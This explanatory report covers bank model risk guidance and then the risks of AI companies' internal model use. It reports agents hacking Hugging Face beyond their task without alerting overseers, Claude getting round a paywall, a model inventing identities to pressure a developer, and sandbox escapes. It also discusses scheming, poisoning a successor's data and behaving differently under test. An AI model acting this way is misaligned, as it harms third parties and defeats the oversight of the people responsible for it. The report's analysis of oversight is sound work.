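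The analyst enters the spreadsheet in the inventory with its purpose, data and owner. The bank ranks it as important because its result determines how much the bank sets aside for bad loans. It would rank much lower if the bank used it only for $1 million of loans to its own staff.

A validator from another department first checks the model's design, or "conceptual soundness". She finds that the analyst used data only from years when unemployment was falling, so the spreadsheet may be inaccurate in a recession. Next she compares the model's estimates with actual results, which is called outcomes analysis. For one past year, the spreadsheet predicts a default rate of 3%, but the actual rate was 4.5%. On today's loans, that would mean a loss of $36 million instead of $24 million. She also rebuilds the calculation separately to check whether a formula has left out any loans.

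The validator wants the analyst to correct the estimate before anyone uses it, but the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the year's profit, wants it approved as it is. If the validator works for the head of lending, or can't withhold approval, the bank may use the uncorrected estimate even if the validator is right.

After approval, the bank has to notice when the spreadsheet's use changes. The bank may start lending to restaurants, which default more often than the businesses in the analyst's data, or another department may borrow the file to set interest rates. Monitoring and the yearly review give someone a reason to ask how much would now be at stake if the spreadsheet were wrong, a question nobody ever had to ask about the investment analyst's workbook.

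### Why did JPMorgan approve its model anyway?

JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved the faulty VaR model at the end of January 2012, almost ten months after regulators issued the guidance.

The bank's task force later found that the reviewers had not compared the new model's results with the old one's. They had thought this unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. A large fall in the figure would have given them good reason to look for an error before approving the model, although it would not have proved the model wrong, because staff expected the new figure to be lower.

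JPMorgan's reviewers had objected to the manual copying between spreadsheets, but they accepted a promise to automate it, which nobody enforced. They were formally independent but had too little influence to make the bank act on their objection. The bank had most of the process that the guidance described, but it lacked the effective challenge that was supposed to make that process work.

In January 2013 the OCC found the bank's model risk management inadequate and ordered the bank to improve it, along with its oversight of derivatives trading, checks on prices and internal audit. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order to the parent company. That September, US and UK regulators fined the bank about $920 million in total, for failures that went well beyond the model.

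Like JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank responded to exceeding a risk limit by changing the measurement instead of the position. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse in March 2023, it had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022 it changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without removing any risk from the balance sheet. A better model might not have saved the bank, because it failed when its bonds had lost value and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

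### Do these controls reduce losses?

Nobody has good direct evidence that model reviews reduce losses. Panko showed that reviewers find errors, but his experiments did not measure financial losses, and the participants were not under pressure from a boss to reach a particular answer.

Banks' loss records don't show which tool was involved, so they can't be used to tell whether the guidance worked. It is also hard to compare banks that were under the guidance with banks that weren't. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it to all their banks at once in 2011. The third federal regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it only in 2017, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A researcher could compare the FDIC's banks with the others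 between 2011 and 2017, but the FDIC's banks are mostly smaller, and large model losses are too rare to show a clear difference in six years.

The known failures are a biased sample too, because when a validator stops a bad model, no loss occurs and no newspaper reports it. JPMorgan's case shows that a bank can follow the procedure and still approve a bad model, but not how often that happens. The costs are easier to see. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by Orrick, another law firm, notes that the guidance led banks to invest heavily in documentation and regular validation. This work plausibly catches many ordinary mistakes, but it is probably least reliable when a powerful department badly wants a model approved, which may also be when the most money is at stake.

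### What changed in April 2026?

On 17 April 2026, the three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, looser version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold at first; the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
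| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based processes don't count |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed suggestions, including on pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
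| Banks that depart from it | Formally free to do so, but examiners often objected | No criticism for that alone |

Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they use many models or unusually complex ones. Regulators can still act against any bank whose poor model management is unsafe or breaks the law.

The new definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", but a spreadsheet can still be a model. The loan-loss spreadsheet and JPMorgan's VaR model would both still count because they use statistics to make estimates. A workbook that only adds up the bank's loans would not count, and neither would software that follows fixed rules, unless the software is based on a statistical, economic or financial theory. Knight Capital's order router and Public Health England's templates were closer to this kind of fixed-rule software, and even the 2011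 definition probably would not have covered them.

The exclusion is based on the type of calculation, which is a weakness in a system meant to govern tools by what depends on them, because a simple calculation can have very large consequences. JPMorgan's best-known error was an arithmetic mistake, dividing by a sum instead of an average. Reviewers would have had a reason to look at it only because it was part of a statistical model.

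In other respects the new guidance follows the principle more closely than the old guidance did. It explains how to judge a model's importance from its purpose and how much the bank's decisions depend on it. A bank may do little more than list and monitor an unimportant model, but monitoring includes watching for conditions that would make the model important. Banks that do this should notice when a workbook gradually becomes essential.

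The regulators also accept that a bank may sometimes need a model urgently, before it has been fully validated. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. That is sensible, but JPMorgan's reviewers also allowed a model to be used on a condition that nobody followed up.

### What applies to generative and agentic AI?

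Generative AI produces text, code or images, and agentic AI can also take actions, such as making a payment. The regulators excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, is still covered.

A bank that uses an excluded tool must still decide how to control it under its general risk management and governance practices. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the exclusion does not exempt these tools from the expectations that apply to a bank's other activities. The exclusion may have changed little for some tools. The 2011 definition of a model required a numerical output, so a chatbot that summarises contracts was arguably never a model, although the Federal Reserve said that qualitative approaches should also have "a rigorous control process". The exclusion matters more when a bank uses generative AI to estimate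 something, such as a borrower's chance of default.

In April the OCC announced that the three regulators would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had apparently not done so by early December. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported a similar request from the regulators more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

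By June, regulators were already asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners could use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

The most detailed step came on 4 November, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's name for AI in general. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks classify AI by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority it has, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated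 model that only drafts internal documents. This is almost the opposite of the April guidance, which excludes rule-based software however much depends on it.

The framework also addresses topics that the 2011 guidance largely omitted. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deploying an AI system, including which data and systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. A bank may also treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. But almost all of this is optional. The framework gives examiners points to consider and sets no new requirements for banks.

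### Was it right to narrow the scope?

Supporters of the change argue that examiners had turned flexible guidance into rigid rules. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a May speech that supervisors had over time stretched the guidance "beyond its original purpose". The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law, and Orrick reports complaints that small community banks suffered most. A small bank that has to document a simple spreadsheet as if it were a trading model will have less time to manage its real risks.

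The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, had also asked regulators to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI and to take a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach". It wanted guidance that fit AI better, rather than an exclusion for AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece, defends the exclusion by arguing that any fixed framework would soon be out of date. This argument has some merit, because a yearly validation would mean little for a chatbot whose supplier updates it every month, and outcomes analysis is hard when the same question can get a different answer each time.

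The critics mainly object to the lack of a replacement. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes regulators for leaving AI out just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management, and for giving no date for new guidance. American Banker's earlier piece accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but faults regulators for removing it without replacing it. Its main concern is groups of agents that pass work to one another. A validator can test a single model against known results, but if one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, the bank may make a bad decision even if each agent works as intended.

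Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework partly supports that view because it builds on existing controls. Even so, the critics have the stronger argument about AI. Rapid change is a good reason to drop a yearly timetable, but it is also a reason to check more often. The regulators could have kept the inventory and effective challenge for AI while they worked out how to test it.

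### The UK's wider definition

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a different course in SS1/23, a statement of principles that came into force in May 2024. SS1/23 defines models to include methods with qualitative as well as numerical output, so it can cover a language model that sorts customers' complaints or recommends a decision. It has no general exclusion for generative or agentic AI.

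The PRA also expects banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management, and it kept independent validation as one of its five principles. At JPMorgan, such a manager would have been an obvious person to ask whether anyone had automated the VaR spreadsheets. As in the US, the PRA's principles are expectations rather than binding rules.

SS1/23 defines models broadly, but it applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller lenders. It is also too recent for anyone to judge its effect on losses.

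The PRA differs most from the US on rule-based tools. It accepts that these may not be models, but asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls when such a tool is complex and materially affects business decisions. A program like Knight Capital's order router, which used no statistical theory but had direct access to the stock market, would be a strong candidate for those controls.

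## What do AI companies do with models they have not released, and what could go wrong?

Rules for bank models don't fit programs like Knight Capital's order router well, because these programs act on their own instead of giving someone an estimate. AI companies now rely on many tools that also act. Their best models write code, run experiments, make training data and test other models, often before any customer can use them. Much of this work goes into building the next model.

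Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training examples would make a model better at chemistry. She describes the idea to an AI agent, which writes the code, starts twenty small training runs overnight and drafts a summary of the results. A second model writes thousands of practice questions for the next run, and a third marks the answers. In the morning the researcher decides whether to run a larger, much more expensive trial. A few years ago, people would have written the code and many of the questions.

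Companies have confirmed some of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. The paper also quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

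Coding is the use with the best figures. Stix and colleagues noted that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. By October 2026 it wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rise began in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company has separately put the average productivity gain at fourfold for staff using an early version of Mythos.

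### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which of these uses count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues exclude any system that customers can also use, whereas Charnock and colleagues include any model, released or not, that a company uses in-house for "privileged tasks". Privileged tasks are those that shape the company's AI research or the systems it runs on, and they include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research.

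| What the company uses the model for | Internal for Stix and colleagues? | Internal for Charnock and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Yes | Yes |
| A released model writes training code | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model drafts press releases | Yes | No |
| A released model drafts press releases | No | No |

Under the first definition, a model that writes training code stops being internally deployed on the day the company releases it, even if it keeps doing the same work with the same access. Charnock and colleagues chose their wording to avoid this. But their definition leaves out unreleased models that do other jobs, including some of the most worrying ones. For example, it would not cover an unreleased model that an employee used to look for weaknesses in a rival's computers, because that is not a privileged task.

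Neither definition clearly covers a model that the company is still training or testing. This gap matters because a model can do harm at that stage too, as METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Stix and colleagues also cover only the most advanced general-purpose systems, arguing that small, specialised ones seldom pose severe risks. They make an exception for models that monitor other models, since a small monitor may be all that protects the company's systems from a larger model.

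Internal use of released models may also escape scrutiny, because tests before a release mostly concern what customers might do with a model. Those tests may reveal little about what the same model could do with access to the code that trains its successor.

### How does an internal version differ from the one customers use?

Developers train a released chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and they may add filters that block harmful answers. Company staff may use a version without these protections. METR describes "helpful-only" image generators, which developers train to produce whatever a user asks for. Researchers can have good reasons to want a language model like this. For example, a team checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon will learn little if the model refuses every question.

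Permissions may differ even more. A customer's agent can reach only the files and services that the customer connects to it, usually the customer's own. An agent inside an AI company may be able to reach training code, unpublished experiments and the computers that train new models. It might also reach a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to copy the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell outsiders which uses they forbid, such as letting a model change its own weights, open customer data without supervision or put code into service without a person's approval.

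Internal models also have different users. A released model may have millions, most of them strangers to the company, while an internal one might have a few hundred, all employees. That should reduce casual abuse, but each employee may be able to do more with the model than any customer could. Stix and colleagues point out that other AI systems can also have privileged access, so one agent can give work to another.

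An internal version is not necessarily less safe overall than a released one, because a company can record everything its own agents do, which it may be unable to do for a customer with strict privacy terms. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether companies applied less scrutiny to internal systems. Some evidence has appeared since, mostly from reviews that the companies invited.

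### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps companies improve their models faster, everyone has less time to find a problem in one model before the next is in use. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

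The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measurement used an index that combines the results of many standard tests into one score for each model. METR compared the growth in Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025:

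acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before.

Scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, for example by 19 points a year instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration never happened. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison. METR allows for both possibilities in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

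METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's rate of progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's help, progress would then be about 1.18 times as fast as before. METR calls its 80% estimate very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A better test would be to have some research teams work without AI for several months, but a company in a close race is unlikely to agree to that.

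The measured gains are on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged progress on messier work might have sped up less. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back further acceleration.

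Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

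METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Their expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the finding.

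### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind had reached almost the opposite conclusion a month earlier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning across the whole process from research idea to finished model. The company accepted that AI was automating some parts of the work, but found that people were still involved. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's own index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

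It may seem strange that AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research, but simple arithmetic shows how. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on coding, and suppose that AI makes coding *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

If coding takes half of a 100-day project and becomes eight times as fast, the team needs about six days for the code and still needs 50 for everything else, so the project takes about 56 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding takes only a tenth of the time, the project takes about 91 days, a speed-up of 1.1. The team might spend the rest of the time waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to try. Google DeepMind's researchers may spend less of their time on coding than Anthropic's, or may use AI for fewer of the other tasks.

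Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. Morris (2026), in a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan reprinted in Arabic, quotes the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, under a headline that translates as "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves". In the same interview he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The position may have changed in the intervening weeks, or he may have meant that AI helped without speeding up the overall trend.

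The two companies were also addressing different audiences. A safety report that finds no acceleration reassures regulators, while an interview about self-improving AI may impress investors. METR's assessment is better evidence than either, despite the redactions, because outsiders decided what it concluded. But it covers only one company, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both have been right about themselves.

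### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a company's best model in internal use and its best released model. Public estimates are scarce because outsiders can test only released models and companies seldom publish scores for the others. Anthropic made an exception for Mythos by publishing detailed test results before release, so for a short time anyone could compare an internal model with released ones.

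Most of the other evidence is indirect. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that the released models alone could support the argument that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. This shows that the unreleased models were ahead of the trend in the released ones, but not by how much.

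The gap can also be expressed in time. If a company uses each model internally for a while before releasing it, then roughly

gap = delay before release × rate of progress.

Suppose the delay is three months. At Anthropic's earlier pace, the internal model would be three months of progress ahead. At 1.9 times that pace, the same delay would put it ahead by what would earlier have been 5.7 months of progress. Faster research therefore widens the gap unless companies shorten the delay, which would leave them less time for testing.

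Even with the same model, a company may get better results than its customers by running it longer or running many copies at once. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how they divide computing power between internal and public models. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who puts the companies' advantage at "like 10,000x more compute". That is a loose guess, and computing power does not translate directly into ability, but comparing test scores alone would miss this advantage.

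Stix and colleagues expect some companies to stop releasing their best models altogether. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work might earn a company more by improving its next model than by answering customers' questions. A company might also want to hide its progress from competitors. If companies did withhold their best models, the gap between internal and public models would no longer close at each release, and outsiders would have no good way to measure it.

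### Has internal use already harmed outsiders?

In at least one serious case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, over six days in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had blamed only one or two agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, trying to find a way past a common test of hacking ability.

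In many of their messages, the agents acknowledged that attacking real companies was not part of the task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that, after acknowledging this, wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

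OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company later published its own 37-page account and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent one. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is therefore much stronger on the attack than on how OpenAI prepared for it or responded.

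Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so this was third-party harm. It was serious because the agents broke into another company's systems, and it could have been much worse if the agent that considered deleting things had done so. It was still far from the catastrophes many people worry about. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

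Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report of a smaller incident at Anthropic, in which Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts for the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, without being asked to. Anthropic says Claude obtained only total counts and did not reach individual voters' records. In a separate case, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. This was not Anthropic's own internal use, and the institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

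### A misaligned model could corrupt its successor

Safety researchers worry most that a model with an unintended aim could pass it on to its successor. Training could give a model such an aim without the developers' tests revealing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model, if used for research, could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison the data that trains its successor. A successor with the same aim would probably be more capable and have wider access than its predecessor. The harm might reach the public only when the company releases the successor or someone exploits a weakness in the code.

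Poisoned data could be hard to find. Suppose a model writes 100,000 training examples, and 500 of them reward the successor for hiding its mistakes. A reviewer who reads 200 examples at random would find one bad example on average, but has a 37% chance of finding none. Even a reviewer who did find one might take it for an ordinary mistake and delete it without looking for the other 499.

Nobody has publicly documented a company's model deliberately corrupting its successor in this way. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that part of this could happen, since agents used their access in ways nobody intended and did not report it. But they were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. To corrupt a successor on purpose, a model would need an aim that lasted beyond its current task, and it would have to hide that aim from people looking for it. Stix and colleagues call such covert pursuit of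 misaligned goals "scheming". The attack doesn't show that current models have such lasting aims, though it weakens the assumption that one agent will report another's misbehaviour.

Experiments give some idea of how often models exceed their permissions. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and tested its models there. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

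A drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. That rate does not apply to everyday work, where most tasks give an agent no reason to leave its sandbox and the sandbox should be stronger. The rate could also be too low, because a model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

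For now, people's involvement limits what a misaligned model could do. METR found that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, so such a model would still have to get its changes past a person. That protection will weaken if the "signs of life" lead to research that people only supervise.

### Misuse by insiders

A powerful model could also cause harm by doing exactly what an employee with bad intentions wants. METR's essay suggests that staff might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. An engineer with access to a version that never refuses could tell it to find and exploit weaknesses in another organisation's computers. If the company had not announced the model, the target would not know that such an attack was possible. Tests before release would not help if staff had already been using the model for months.

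In the past, anyone planning something on this scale would usually have needed many skilled people, some of whom might have objected or told the police. With enough capable agents, a few people could do it alone. Stix and colleagues also warn that if AI research sped up dramatically inside one company, its leaders could threaten democracy by gaining economic or political power that governments and the public had no chance to notice or oppose.

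METR and Stix and colleagues present these as predictions, and METR's essay gives no example of an employee who has misused an unreleased model. An insider would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often lesser misuse occurs. The larger scenario is more speculative, because it depends on research speeding up far more than METR measured and on nobody inside the company speaking out.

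### Theft of a model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the company's help, remove its safeguards through further training and use it without anyone watching. Stolen notes on how the company trained the model could help a competitor or a government build its own version.

METR points out that the danger of someone copying a model's weights begins when the company trains the model, whether or not anyone uses it. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but neither step helps if someone has already copied the weights. As with the Ministry of Defence's list of Afghan applicants, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

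METR accepts that hiding a model's existence offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. But secrecy also keeps the public from preparing for what the model can do. If people know that a model can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened, for example, they can be more suspicious of what they see.

METR's account of theft is also a prediction, and it cites no actual case. The essay also raises the possibility that a misaligned model would copy its own weights out of the company, which would combine this route with the previous ones. The sandbox results are only weak evidence for that, because a model that breaks its limits by using a file it shouldn't have may just be trying to finish its task.

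### Ordinary errors in automated research

A model can also cause harm by mistake. For example, an agent might write a script that scores a safety test and counts blank answers as safe. A model that often crashes while handling dangerous requests would then appear very safe. If other agents used that score to choose between training methods, the company would adopt the method that produced the most crashes. Once engineers fixed the crashes, the model would answer the dangerous requests, and nobody would remember that its good score came from blank answers.

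This is much like a wrong formula that an analyst copies into next quarter's workbook, except that agents can make the copies in minutes. More output also puts more pressure on reviewers. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes a week, two of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors. On average, 0.8 errors a week get through. If the team makes eight times as many changes with the same error rate and equally thorough review, 6.4 errors get through. But the reviewers would have an eighth of the time for each change, so they would probably be less thorough. If they catch only 30% of the errors, 11.2 get through.

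AI could also reduce the problem. A model may make fewer mistakes than a tired engineer, and it can review code faster than any person could. But a model that checks its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may repeat the original mistake. In 2024, CrowdStrike's validation program approved a faulty update because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the people who wrote it. Two copies of one model could easily misinterpret a blank answer in the same way.

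The conditions for this route already exist. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, and if 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, about 12% did not. It is still only a prediction that an ordinary error will pass through automated research into a released model and seriously harm someone outside the company. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. Investigators could read the messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, but a scoring mistake leaves no message about breaking rules, and the people affected would see only a model that behaved badly.

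## What checks do AI companies place on internal use?

Outsiders may be unable to detect harm that a model does inside a company, so the company's own checks matter more than they would for a product. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their checks in the most detail. Both use AI to monitor internal agents, and both have paused training after something went wrong. Google DeepMind and Meta have published less about internal use.

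### Is there a review before internal use begins?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a "pre-internal-deployment review process", which, as its name implies, takes place before staff start using a model. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards for the internal stage.

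Both companies appear to apply these checks when a model moves into internal use, while Google DeepMind and Meta tie theirs to what a model can do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach set levels of ability at AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta limits access to a model it considers high-risk to a core research team, and stops development if the risk is critical. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model could be very good at automating research without triggering these restrictions.

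Reviewing models only once they reach a set level of ability saves effort on weak models, but it works only if the company measures ability early enough. A model might reach that level halfway through training, when staff are already using an early version.

Outside safety tests can also come too late for internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked companies whether outsiders had finished these tests before broad internal deployment. One answer was that outsiders had finished the tests for hacking and scheming by then, and another was that they had finished testing only afterwards.

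All four companies took part in a pilot study of the agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR looked at the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission or control.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before internal use | Separate review | Alignment tests | Safety case for large-scale use | Limits on who has access |
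| Trigger | Move into internal use | Move into internal use | Set level of research ability | High or critical risk |
| Who or what can stop it | Managers; software blocks some actions | Managers; software pauses some tasks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Monitoring | Most agent use | Coding agents and some long tasks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside checks | METR's pilot and later reviews | METR's pilot; METR and Redwood Research on one incident | METR's pilot | METR's pilot |

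"Unclear" means the public doesn't know whether a company has a check, since the company may have one it hasn't described. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends assuming that a company can't see all its internal AI use unless it says it can. A company's silence is weak evidence that a check is missing, but only the company has the records that would show whether it is.

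### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's 186-page August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, is the best-documented case. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also revealed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a rule that required safety documents only at launch would not have covered it.

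Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credited Anthropic with disclosing problems, some of them alarming, that it could have kept private. But Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months, so a model that went into internal use on 16 July could be in use for months before a report covered it.

Anthropic considers its own use of its models more dangerous than its customers' use for at least some kinds of misalignment. If the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain situations, the company thinks customers' use is much less likely to lead to a catastrophe.

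Anthropic argues that the risk is low, first because its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model in most situations. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is easier to miss, but Anthropic expects little harm from that too. As a last defence, it monitors the models and blocks dangerous actions.

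Anthropic thinks this last defence would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the models not having harmful aims, or not being able to act on them unnoticed.

Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence against undetected pervasive misalignment in its current models: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together.

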